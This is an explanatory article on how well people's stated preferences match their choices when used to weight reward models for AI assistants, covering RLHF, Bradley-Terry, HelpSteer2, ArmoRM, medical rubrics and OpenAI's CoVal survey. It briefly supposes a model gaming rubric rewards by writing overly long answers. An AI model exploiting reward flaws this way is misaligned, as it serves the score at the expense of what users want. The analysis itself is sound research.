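# How reliable users' stated preferences are for training AI assistants

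## Stated preferences, choices and the reward a model is trained on

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on human opinion. A language model first learns from a very large body of text. The developer then collects people's judgments of its answers and trains it further to give the kind of answer they judged well. Developers also ask people directly what they want, through surveys about how much accuracy or creativity matters and settings pages with a box for instructions. The replies can end up as numbers in the formula that scores an assistant's answers. But a person's replies and judgments can disagree. For example, someone can say in a survey that accuracy comes first, then pick a longer and friendlier answer over a more accurate one.

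A stated preference is what a person says matters to them, whether in a rating, ranking, survey answer or instruction. A revealed preference is what a person's choices or ratings of particular options imply they value. Elicitation is the procedure that produces either one, including the wording, format, order and timing of the questions.

Surveys mostly ask about attributes, which are general qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity. A response has concrete features, which are measurable properties of its text such as word count, lists or refusal phrases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's survey answers with their ratings of AI responses. It connects attributes to features through the "lens model", an old idea from the psychology of judgment. In this model, readers cannot observe a quality like informativeness directly, so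 they infer it from cues in the text, which may be good or bad guides.

A weight is how much a given difference in one attribute changes an overall score. Most of the dispute about stated preferences is about whether people's judgments match the weights they report.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way to train an assistant on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of current practice, describe three stages:

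1. People hired as annotators read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Some designs ask for a rating of a single response instead.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these judgments. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for the responses that people prefer.
3. The assistant produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant toward whatever scores high.

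Nobody reads most of the responses in the third stage, so a wrong weight in the reward model changes the assistant's behaviour in a way nobody chose.

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

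where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible under this formula.

In a large reward model a neural network computes r, and no one can simply read its weights on accuracy or creativity off a page. The simplest kind of reward, and the one that a rubric with points for each quality amounts to, is a weighted sum:

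r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the response's scores on k attributes, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Decision analysts used this formula long before there were AI assistants, and they also had to work out where to get the weights. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed the methods then in use and sorted them into two families. In the direct methods, the analyst asks about the attributes themselves, for example by having a person divide 100 points among them. This takes only a few judgments but assumes that people know what matters to them. In the indirect methods, a person evaluates whole options, and a regression (a statistical fit) finds the weights that best reproduce those evaluations. This usually takes many more judgments but doesn't rely on that assumption. A user survey is a direct method, while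 fitting a reward model to comparisons is an indirect one.

Asking people about their preferences is complicated because many answers do not include weights. Suppose a person only ranks four attributes. One conversion that John and Edwards describe turns the ranking into weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another, which uses the reciprocals of the ranks, gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Both sets of weights are consistent with the person's ranking, so the analyst has to choose between them.

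### An invented example

In a made-up example, two responses to the same question have scores between 0 and 1 for accuracy and completeness. Response A is slightly more accurate, but Response B covers much more of what the user asked. In a survey, people gave accuracy a weight of 0.9 and completeness 0.1, but weights of 0.5 each best fit their actual choices.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Score with stated weights | Score with choice-derived weights |
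|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Response B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

With the stated weights, A scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 and B scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72, so A leads by 0.05. With the choice-derived weights, B leads by 0.15. Multiplying these leads by 4 gives 0.2 and 0.6, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to choice probabilities of about 55% for A under the stated weights and about 65% for B under the choice-derived weights. An assistant would therefore drift toward answers like A if trained on the stated weights and toward answers like B if trained on the choice-derived ones.

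A wins if the weight on accuracy is above 0.8, and B wins if it is below. An error in the survey therefore reverses the result for this pair only if it moves the weight across 0.8. A modest error could do that, but estimating 0.82 when the true weight is 0.98 would leave the result unchanged.

The multiplier of 4 is arbitrary here, but it matters in a real system because it sets how strongly differences in score affect people's choices. With a multiplier of 1, the probabilities would be 51% and 54%, close to coin flips. With 20, they would be 73% and 95%. Comparisons provide information about the multiplier because they show how consistently people choose the higher-scoring response, which a survey asking people to rate importance from 0 to 100 doesn't show.

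Nor do weights matter equally for every pair. If A were better on both attributes, any positive weights would pick it. John and Edwards make the general point: when attributes are unrelated or tend to rise together across the options, nearly any weighting gives nearly the same composite scores, equal weights included. Weights start to count once the options that are worse in every respect drop out, because the remaining ones are good at one thing at the expense of another. They count, in other words, for the hard comparisons. (The weights recovered from choices also depend on how widely the options on offer vary, which is a complication for any comparison with a survey.)

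### Do people know their own weights?

Psychologists were testing this decades before RLHF. The standard experiment works like the indirect method above. A judge evaluates a few dozen options described on several attributes, and a regression estimates how much weight the judge gave each attribute. The experimenter then asks the judge to report those weights. The match between the estimated and reported weights is called self-insight. In a 1971 review quoted by John and Edwards, Slovic and Lichtenstein found "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". That finding became widely known, and John and Edwards suspected that it discouraged research on asking people for their weights at all.

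Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) had professional stockbrokers and business students evaluate 64 companies described on eight two-level factors, then divide 100 points among the factors to show how much weight they had given each. The correlation between the average reported weights and the average weights recovered from the evaluations was 0.79 for the students and 0.34 for the brokers. Slovic guessed that the students had recently learned the steps of an evaluation and could still recite them, while the brokers evaluated companies more or less automatically. Summers and colleagues (1970) found that people judging the economic growth of poor countries reported using far more attributes than had any detectable effect on their judgments.

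John and Edwards still thought the pessimism was unjustified, partly because a recovered weight can be computed in more than one way. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that moving one attribute from worst to best raises a judge's rating by three points, and moving another raises it by one. The weights are 75% and 25% if measured by the size of the effect, but 90% and 10% if measured by the share of variation in the ratings that each attribute explains, because that share is proportional to the square of the effect. A judge who reports 75% and 25% has perfect self-insight on the first measure but seems to overstate the weight of the minor attribute on the second.

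This happened in practice. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1969), Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on eleven factors. The brokers' reported weights agreed closely with the size-of-effect measure, while the explained-variation measure gave more extreme weights. Brehmer and Qvarnström (1976) approached the matter from the other end: they told people the true ratio between two weights and watched how people applied it. People treated a weight as a slope, meaning how far the judgment moves when the attribute moves, and on that reading much of the earlier discrepancy disappeared. (Slovic's brokers also did something that no list of weights can express, whether reported or recovered. How much one factor counted for them depended on the others.)

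Perhaps the most informative numbers in the review come from Cook and Stewart (1975), who compared seven ways of asking people how much weight they gave each attribute. Participants judged applicants for financial aid on three attributes and applicants to graduate school on seven. The squared correlations between the weighted sums and people's actual judgments were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Financial aid (3 attributes) | Graduate admissions (7 attributes) |
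|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no one asked | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reported weights, average of seven methods | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Weights recovered by regression | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Asking people for their weights closed about two thirds of the gap between knowing nothing and the best fit in the three-attribute task, and about half of it in the seven-attribute task. This indicates considerable self-insight, though the test slightly favors the reported weights because equal weights already do quite well. The decline from three attributes to seven is discouraging for surveys that ask users about a long list of qualities.

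Later opinion has settled on a middle position. Chen and colleagues, citing Slovic and Lichtenstein and a 1992 study by Reilly and Doherty, call self-insight "real but partial" and say it depends on how it is measured. They note that the weights people describe may poorly match the statistical weights inferred from their judgments for three reasons: the person lacks insight, the person judges inconsistently, or the analyst measured cues that do not correspond to the attributes the person meant. Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that both sets of weights are inferences about the judge, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show which is wrong.

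In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family physicians tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had derived statistically from their decisions.

### Explanations of one's own choices

People can report their reasons as well as weights. The best-known criticism of such reports is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. A person can be unaware that something influenced a response, or even that the response occurred.

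In their most famous demonstration, passers-by in a shop evaluated a row of articles of clothing and said which was best. In one version, the articles were identical pairs of nylon stockings, and shoppers picked the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the goods. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no one mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

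Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain why they like something by consulting a theory about what normally makes someone like it, rather than by looking inward. As Chen and colleagues stress, these reports are therefore accurate when the theory is right and wrong when the real influence is one that nobody would think of. When users say in a survey that an AI's false statements put them off, their theory is plausible and probably correct. But few people have a theory about how bullet points affect them, so a survey may miss that influence.

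How far the argument reaches is still in dispute. Early critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's own experiments found clear evidence that participants did have access to them. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics who lean on the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about in the first place. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the paper's legacy "mixed": everyone cites it, but they knew of no experimental programme that carried it on. (Their own experiments, in which people defend choices they never made, are an attempt at one.)

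Chen and colleagues distinguish between describing an impression and naming its cause, which is a useful distinction for AI feedback. "I chose this response because it was helpful" can be a true description of how the response struck the reader, but it may leave out what produced that impression, such as the content, length or confident tone. A survey answer can therefore be honest and accurate about attributes such as helpfulness while giving a developer little guidance about concrete features.

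### Attention at the moment of asking

Another reason to expect a gap is that asking people how important something is can make it seem more important to them. In *Does living in California make people happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California to rate satisfaction with life as a whole and with particular aspects of it. Some answered for themselves, others for a similar person in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their own lives. Those who answered for someone else expected the Californian to be happier, and a statistical analysis traced that expectation to climate and cultural opportunities. Californians did like their weather more, as a summary at Econlib (2010) points out, but it added little to their overall satisfaction.

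Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion. People judging a life give an easily observed, distinctive difference more weight than it has in that life. The stated importance of an attribute also depended on the comparison that the question brought to mind. Students rated climate as more important for someone living in the other region than for someone in their own. Salience is the general word for how readily a feature comes to mind or catches the eye, whatever its importance to the person.

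An importance survey draws attention to attributes by naming them. A respondent who reads "how important is safety to you?" is thinking about safety, so it is reasonable to suspect that the answer overstates how much safety matters when the same person compares two recipes for lentil soup. This is an extrapolation, because Schkade and Kahneman studied predictions about happiness in places where people did not live, not choices between texts. The illusion could also work the other way round. Showing two responses side by side draws attention to their visible differences, which could lead people to give too much weight to length because it is easier to see than truth.

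Slovic went further in a 1995 article on the construction of preference. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, he argued that people build a preference when a question requires one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. Much of the evidence comes from people responding differently to questions that should be equivalent. In a preference reversal, a person chooses A over B in a direct comparison but rates B higher on a numerical scale. In a framing effect, people make different decisions when given a "90% survival rate" than when given a "10% mortality rate", though the two are equivalent.

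In an experiment on holiday spots, one of two spots had more to be said both for and against it. Two thirds of the people who had to choose a spot chose that one, and nearly half of the people who had to cancel a spot cancelled it. The two shares added up to 115%, but they would have added up to 100% if both groups had followed a single underlying ranking. Presumably people asked to choose looked for reasons to choose, people asked to cancel looked for reasons to cancel, and this spot offered more of both.

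If Slovic is right, part of the gap between stated and revealed preferences does not come from error, because people construct their preferences from one set of considerations when they rate how important something is and from another when they choose between two responses. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that some preferences stay the same over time, survive a change of wording and predict what people do. People probably rely on preferences like these when one response is clearly better.

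### Choices as a standard

Most of the evidence above against relying on stated preferences also counts against relying on choices. The holiday experiment and framing effects both concern choices. The stocking study is usually cited as a warning about explanations, but it gives at least as much reason to distrust choices. A reward model fitted to those shoppers' picks, with position among its inputs, would learn a large positive weight on being at the right-hand end of the row. Every one of the shoppers would have rejected that as a preference of theirs, so on this point their stated preferences were the better guide to what they wanted from a pair of stockings.

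Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, but they too have reservations about relying on behaviour. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue that revealed preference is "not automatically superior". People act against their own values through inattention or weak self-control, as when a driver believes life is priceless but doesn't wear a seatbelt. Behaviour also has several causes that an analyst cannot easily separate. Dangerous jobs pay more, but they differ from safe jobs in other ways, so the extra pay is a poor measure of what workers would accept for the risk. The people who take such jobs also have atypical attitudes to danger.

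Ghafouri and colleagues write that RLHF assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many annotators' choices recovers the signal. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot be used to test these assumptions. If an annotator picks response A over response B in 75% of contexts, the formula gives a score difference of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this can be a sensible way to represent a real but weak preference. But the formula would give the same difference if the annotator had no view and picked A 75% of the time because they tend to click on whichever response appears first.

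John and Edwards also saw a circularity in scoring reported weights by how well they reproduce people's judgments of whole options. If those judgments were fully reliable, analysts could simply ask for them and would not need weights or models. Analysts build models because the judgments are noisy and because people, including trained experts, are bad at combining many pieces of information at once. The scoring therefore uses as its standard the same judgments that the model was supposed to improve on.

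A better test needs an outcome outside the experiment, and John and Edwards found one in a field study of job seekers by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford (1971). Thirty people, half of them with job experience, evaluated job descriptions on five attributes and reported how much weight they gave each attribute. For the experienced half, weights estimated by regression reproduced the evaluations better than the reported weights did, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.62. But the job people accepted ranked first more often under the reported weights (for 10 of the 15 experienced people and 8 of the 15 inexperienced) than under the regression weights (7 and 2).

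The sample is tiny, and people did not always take the job they wanted, because some posts were no longer available by the time of the interview and some interviews went badly. John and Edwards also acknowledge that this noise may have favoured the reported weights. Even so, for the experienced job seekers, the weights that better matched their judgments on paper were worse at predicting where they went to work.

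## How attribute weights are set in reward models and scoring rubrics

The researchers who studied the job seekers could ask people for their weights or fit weights to their evaluations. AI developers do both, and they can also have experts such as physicians decide how much each quality should count, or search for the weights that score best on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Each source has its own kind of error. For example, a physician's weights can be medically sound but not match what patients want, and weights tuned to a benchmark reflect its designers' idea of a good answer.

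### HelpSteer2 and weights tuned to a benchmark

The chip maker NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, in June 2024. Newer reward models have overtaken the ones it produced, but it is still useful here because Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, published their weights and explained how they chose them. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

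- helpfulness
- correctness, which includes completeness
- coherence
- complexity, from language a child could follow to the language of an expert
- verbosity, meaning length relative to what the prompt called for

The finished dataset has 21,362 responses, two for each prompt. At least three annotators rated each response, and at first they often disagreed. NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, kept only the three ratings that agreed best for each response, and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. It discarded about half of all ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may have come from individual preferences, so the filtering probably removed real differences in taste as well as careless ratings.

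The reward model predicts all five ratings for a new response. Training needs a single score, so Wang and colleagues took a weighted sum of the ratings. They did this for two reward models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

| Attribute | 70B model, training score | 70B model, benchmark score | 340B model, benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
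| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | not used | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | not used | −0.40 | −0.33 |

(The 0.30 comes from the model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*. The paper has a misprint there.)

In one example from the annotation guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 each for complexity and verbosity. A response that gives the same answer in a full sentence gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2 on the same five attributes. With the training weights, "No" scores 0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 = 7.60 and the full sentence scores 6.95. The five benchmark weights also count complexity and verbosity, which leaves "No" at 7.60 and lowers the full sentence to 6.95 + 0.55 × 1 − 0.40 × 2 = 6.70.

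Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a response marked as better and one marked as worse. They didn't ask users or annotators how much each attribute should count. They then reported accuracies of 88.8% and 92.0% for the two models on the same benchmark, so these results are not independent evidence for the weights. The search probably didn't inflate the results by much, though, because it adjusted only five numbers and used almost 3,000 tasks.

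It would be a mistake to read these weights as importance. Both reward models learned from the same ratings, yet the weight on helpfulness is 0.65 in one and 0.30 in the other. The likely reason is that helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the data, so the search could move weight from one to the other at little cost. The weight on complexity is stranger. All else equal, going from the simplest language to an expert's adds 2.2 points, as much as 2.75 points of correctness on a scale that only goes up to 4. It is hard to imagine users asking for that in a survey. (Fortunately, the training score left complexity out.)

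HelpSteer2 also illustrates how recovered weights depend on how widely the options vary. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in the original 2023 HelpSteer dataset to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop for coherence to stronger models, which wrote nearly all of the responses coherently, so coherence no longer separated the good ones from the bad. A developer who inferred importance from the correlations alone would miss this and conclude that people had come to care less about coherence.

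A large weight on an attribute doesn't guarantee that the assistant improves on it. Correctness had the largest weight in the training score, but an assistant trained on that score with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, dropped from 0.60 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. A second assistant, trained with a different algorithm, rose to 0.63, though most of its gain came from an earlier round of training that used the annotators' helpfulness ratings directly.

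The closest thing to a check of the weights against people's choices is Prior Sets, an optional part of RewardBench made up of test sets from older preference datasets, including comparisons that people made for Anthropic. The two NVIDIA models got 66.5% and 67.4% of these right, while several competitors scored above 74%. Wang and colleagues left Prior Sets out of their overall results because many competitors had trained on matching data and because the labels seem to contain errors. These are reasonable objections that make the low scores weak evidence against the weights, but they also leave the weights untested on users' choices.

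NVIDIA's later work relied less on a weighted sum. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared models that predict ratings with Bradley-Terry models, which are fitted to comparisons. The best rating model predicted only helpfulness, a single overall rating, so it had no weights to set. It scored 93.0% on RewardBench, while the best model fitted to comparisons alone scored 92.7%. Fitting the helpfulness model to comparisons as a second step raised its score to 93.7%.

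### ArmoRM and weights that change with the prompt

Fixed weights treat a maths problem and a request for dangerous instructions the same way. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, thought this too rigid. (This is a different Wang.) On a prompt that could easily lead to an unsafe answer, they wanted safety to count for a lot, and on a maths problem they wanted it to count for very little. Their reward model, ArmoRM, works in three steps:

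1. It predicts 19 ratings of a response, such as correctness, honesty, safety and code readability.
2. It corrects each rating for verbosity.
3. A second, much smaller network reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

The 19 ratings come from eight datasets. Human annotators supplied some and GPT-4 supplied others. Wang and colleagues kept human-rated helpfulness and GPT-4-rated helpfulness as separate attributes because the judges had followed different instructions.

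The correction was necessary because most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and with no negative weights the final score would have favoured long responses too. For each rating r, the corrected rating is

r′ = r − λ × verbosity

where Wang and colleagues chose λ, separately for each rating, so that r′ had no correlation with verbosity across a large reference dataset. Suppose λ is 0.5 for helpfulness (an invented value, like the ratings here). A long response with helpfulness 0.80 and verbosity 0.90 drops to 0.35. A short one with 0.65 and 0.30 drops only to 0.50, so it overtakes the long response.

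Removing the whole correlation is a strong measure, because if people want thorough answers and those tend to be longer, it removes credit they deserve. The verbosity rating cannot distinguish detail from repetition, at least if annotators followed something like the HelpSteer2 guidelines, which count a response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Adjusting crowd votes for length raises the same problem.

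The weights are learned from choices between paired responses. Wang and colleagues froze the part of the model that predicts ratings, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the small network and the multiplier on the scores to ten datasets of these choices. The largest dataset, with 340,000 pairs, takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings rather than from people. Anthropic's human comparisons account for another 157,000 pairs.

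ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench (with the older preference datasets counted at half weight), compared with 83.6% for the plain Bradley-Terry reward model it was built on. Wang and colleagues credit the whole design, including the weights that change with the prompt. However, they did not report a version with fixed or equal weights, so the gain could have come from the extra rating data or the verbosity correction rather than the weights. ArmoRM did much better than the plain model on reasoning (97.3% against 86.4%) and on hard chat questions (76.8% against 65.1%). On the older preference datasets, the part closest to ordinary human judgments, it did no better despite its 19 attributes and adjustable weights (74.3% against 74.9%).

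ArmoRM was appealing partly because a developer could look at the weights and notice, for example, that length accounted for most of a score. The ratings behind the weights are harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, traced the layer at which a model's preference between two responses forms. In a reward model with a single score, the preference formed at about the same depth every time, but in ArmoRM the depth varied widely from pair to pair.

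Developers can also fit weights on concrete features. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four measurements to ten language models that they trained on Anthropic's human comparisons: the response's length, whether it refuses, its toxicity and its similarity to the prompt. Part of the reward is a weighted sum of these four features, and another part lets each feature's effect depend on the rest of the text. Adding the features raised the best score from below 0.74 to 0.84 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each feature had only a weak effect alone, and much of the influence came from combinations, which makes sense because a refusal is good in response to some prompts and annoying in response to others. A list of four weights, from a survey or any other source, would therefore have missed a lot of what the annotators were responding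 to.

### Rubrics and points from experts

A scoring rubric replaces broad attributes with a list of specific criteria, often written for a single prompt. If cⱼ is 1 when a response meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the number of points for that criterion, the score is

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (the highest total a response could reach)

In HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria and assigned the points. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark, which covers 5,000 health conversations.

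A made-up rubric of the same kind shows how a weighted sum can favor the worse response. A user has a fever and a stiff neck, which can be signs of meningitis. The physician writing the rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to get urgent care, 3 for asking how long the fever has lasted, 2 for explaining how to take a temperature, and −6 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A response that recommends urgent care and leftover antibiotics, and does nothing else on the list, gets 10 − 6 = 4 points out of a possible 15, or 0.27. A response that only asks how long the fever has lasted and explains how to take a temperature gets 5 points, or 0.33. The second response scores higher even though it never recommends urgent care, which could save the user's life. A careful physician would presumably notice this and give urgent care more points, but the ranking stays wrong unless someone does. The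 survey makes a related point about HealthBench, where the best models doubled their average scores within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies.

The survey's account of HealthBench doesn't mention any comparison between the physicians' points and what patients choose. Such a comparison isn't obviously needed, since a patient may well prefer the response that doesn't send them to hospital, and physicians are asked because they know better. Expert weights reflect what a response ought to contain rather than what users want, and a developer should decide which of the two the reward is supposed to measure.

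The arithmetic HealthBench uses for testing can also produce a reward for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents this use as a generalisation of training on problems with checkable answers, where a maths answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. That is a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. Adding criteria extends the method to questions with no single right answer. The formula works with any weights, whether or not they agree with anyone's choices.

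Rubric rewards have spread quickly since then. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) bases its rubrics on guidance from subject-matter experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of this work, describes one study in which combining checkable answers with rubric rewards did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that deduct credit for bad reasoning steps in maths solutions that reach the right answer. These results support using rubrics, but they don't show whether the weights are right, since good criteria with equal weights could produce the same benefit.

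### From a public survey to written rules

OpenAI has used public opinion without using weights. Its public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported on a survey that compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English.

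The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented prompts on subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained the ranking and rated criteria that OpenAI had written, and they could add criteria of their own. The survey therefore collected both revealed and stated preferences from the same people about the same responses.

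OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had itself been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

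OpenAI tried two procedures for turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points that the automated procedure missed, for example that people would want an assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals and also considered safety policy and risks that the participants had no reason to think about.

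LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, says that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content, rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular people, and deferred a decision on erotica. The concern was that tailored content could enable large-scale manipulation, a risk that asking individuals to rank four responses would not reveal.

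A written rule avoids some of the problems with numerical weights, because nobody has to claim that honesty matters exactly 1.6 times as much as warmth. But a rule to express uncertainty doesn't specify how much clarity to give up for it, so the model that applies the rule determines the trade-off, and OpenAI found that the results could change with the model. OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would endorse the rules it inferred from their rankings of responses.

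### A test of weights that people stated

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues turned answers from the same survey into numbers in *CoVal*. They used participants' ratings of criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). These ratings are stated preferences about specific responses, and unlike the weights in HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, they come directly from what people said mattered.

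The resulting rubrics come in two versions. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as an equally rated one with a single rater. The core version has at most four equally weighted criteria per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility.

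One of the prompts is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The criteria below are based on real ones, but the ratings are invented.

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites data from real trials | 7 | 16 | 14 | yes | no |
| Gives arguments for and against | 6 | 16 | 12 | yes | yes |
| Comes down firmly on one side | −4 | 16 | −8 | yes | no |
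| Explains where the idea came from | 5 | 1 | 5 | no | yes |

The highest possible total is 14 + 12 + 5 = 31. Response A gets 18 points, or 0.58 of that total, and Response B gets 17, or 0.55. If the criteria are weighted equally and the third is reworded as "doesn't come down firmly on one side", B is clearly ahead, meeting three of the four criteria while A meets two.

The choice between stated weights and equal weights can matter. To test how well the scores predicted people's choices, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time. Compared with the combined ranking of everyone who saw the prompt, the full rubrics ordered 75% of pairs correctly and the core rubrics 76%. Chance is 50% for both the individual and combined comparisons.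 The individual figure is lower because people disagree with one another, so no single score can match all of them.

This result supports the use of stated preferences, because what people said about one set of responses predicted how they and others ranked a new set. However, four criteria with equal weights did as well as about fifteen with carefully calculated weights, and the two versions agreed on the order of about 90% of pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the four-criterion core version also dropped and merged criteria, and people's ratings determined which ones it kept. But it suggests that people's statements were mainly useful for identifying what matters and that the exact weights added little, which would fit John and Edwards's observation that equal weights often do nearly as well as any others.

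Most criteria in the full rubrics give points for adding something, so a response would have to be far too long to earn all the points. A model trained on these rubrics might well learn to write overly long responses.

The test was favourable in some respects. For each prompt, participants ranked the most popular original response, a version that a model had rewritten to be more helpful and clear in general, and a version that it had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, which was therefore designed to score well. Participants also wrote their criteria and gave their ratings just after reading and ranking four responses, while the differences were fresh in their minds, which is much easier than saying in the abstract how much accuracy matters. They were judging answers to a hypothetical user's questions, so the study does not show whether the same ratings would predict what people choose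 when the question is their own.

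## Email drafting help: what people said mattered and what they chose

The people who rated criteria for CoVal had just read four responses, and their ratings predicted choices fairly well. In a January 2026 study of email assistants, researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about asking people what they want. They studied when an assistant should offer to draft an email before the user asks, and concluded that people are wrong about why they want help and that relying on their introspection "actively misleads optimization". People in the study did want help with laborious emails, but the evidence that they misreported this is much weaker than it looks.

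### From 750 choices to a correlation

Fifty people who handle a lot of email at work imagined that they were project managers at a large technology company. They read descriptions of incoming requests, two at a time, and picked the one for which they would rather have AI write a draft. They also typed a reason for each choice. A language model had written 16 descriptions, one for every combination of four factors:

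- urgency (urgent or not urgent)
- effort to compose (high or low)
- sender (important or less critical)
- type (routine or novel)

Each person made 15 comparisons, for 750 in all. Afterwards they listed the factors they had considered and ranked the four above by importance.

The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices, which gave each scenario a strength. A scenario has a higher strength if people chose it more often and if it beat stronger scenarios. The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between each factor and the strengths, which measures how much higher the eight scenarios at one level of the factor rank than the eight at the other.

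The correlation for effort was 0.597, which means the eight high-effort scenarios had an average place of 5.75 out of 16 and the eight low-effort ones 11.25. The highest possible correlation for a two-level factor here is 0.87, which would require all eight high-effort scenarios to come first. The correlation for urgency was about 0, so urgent and non-urgent scenarios had nearly the same average place. Yet in the final ranking people put urgency first, with a mean rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18.

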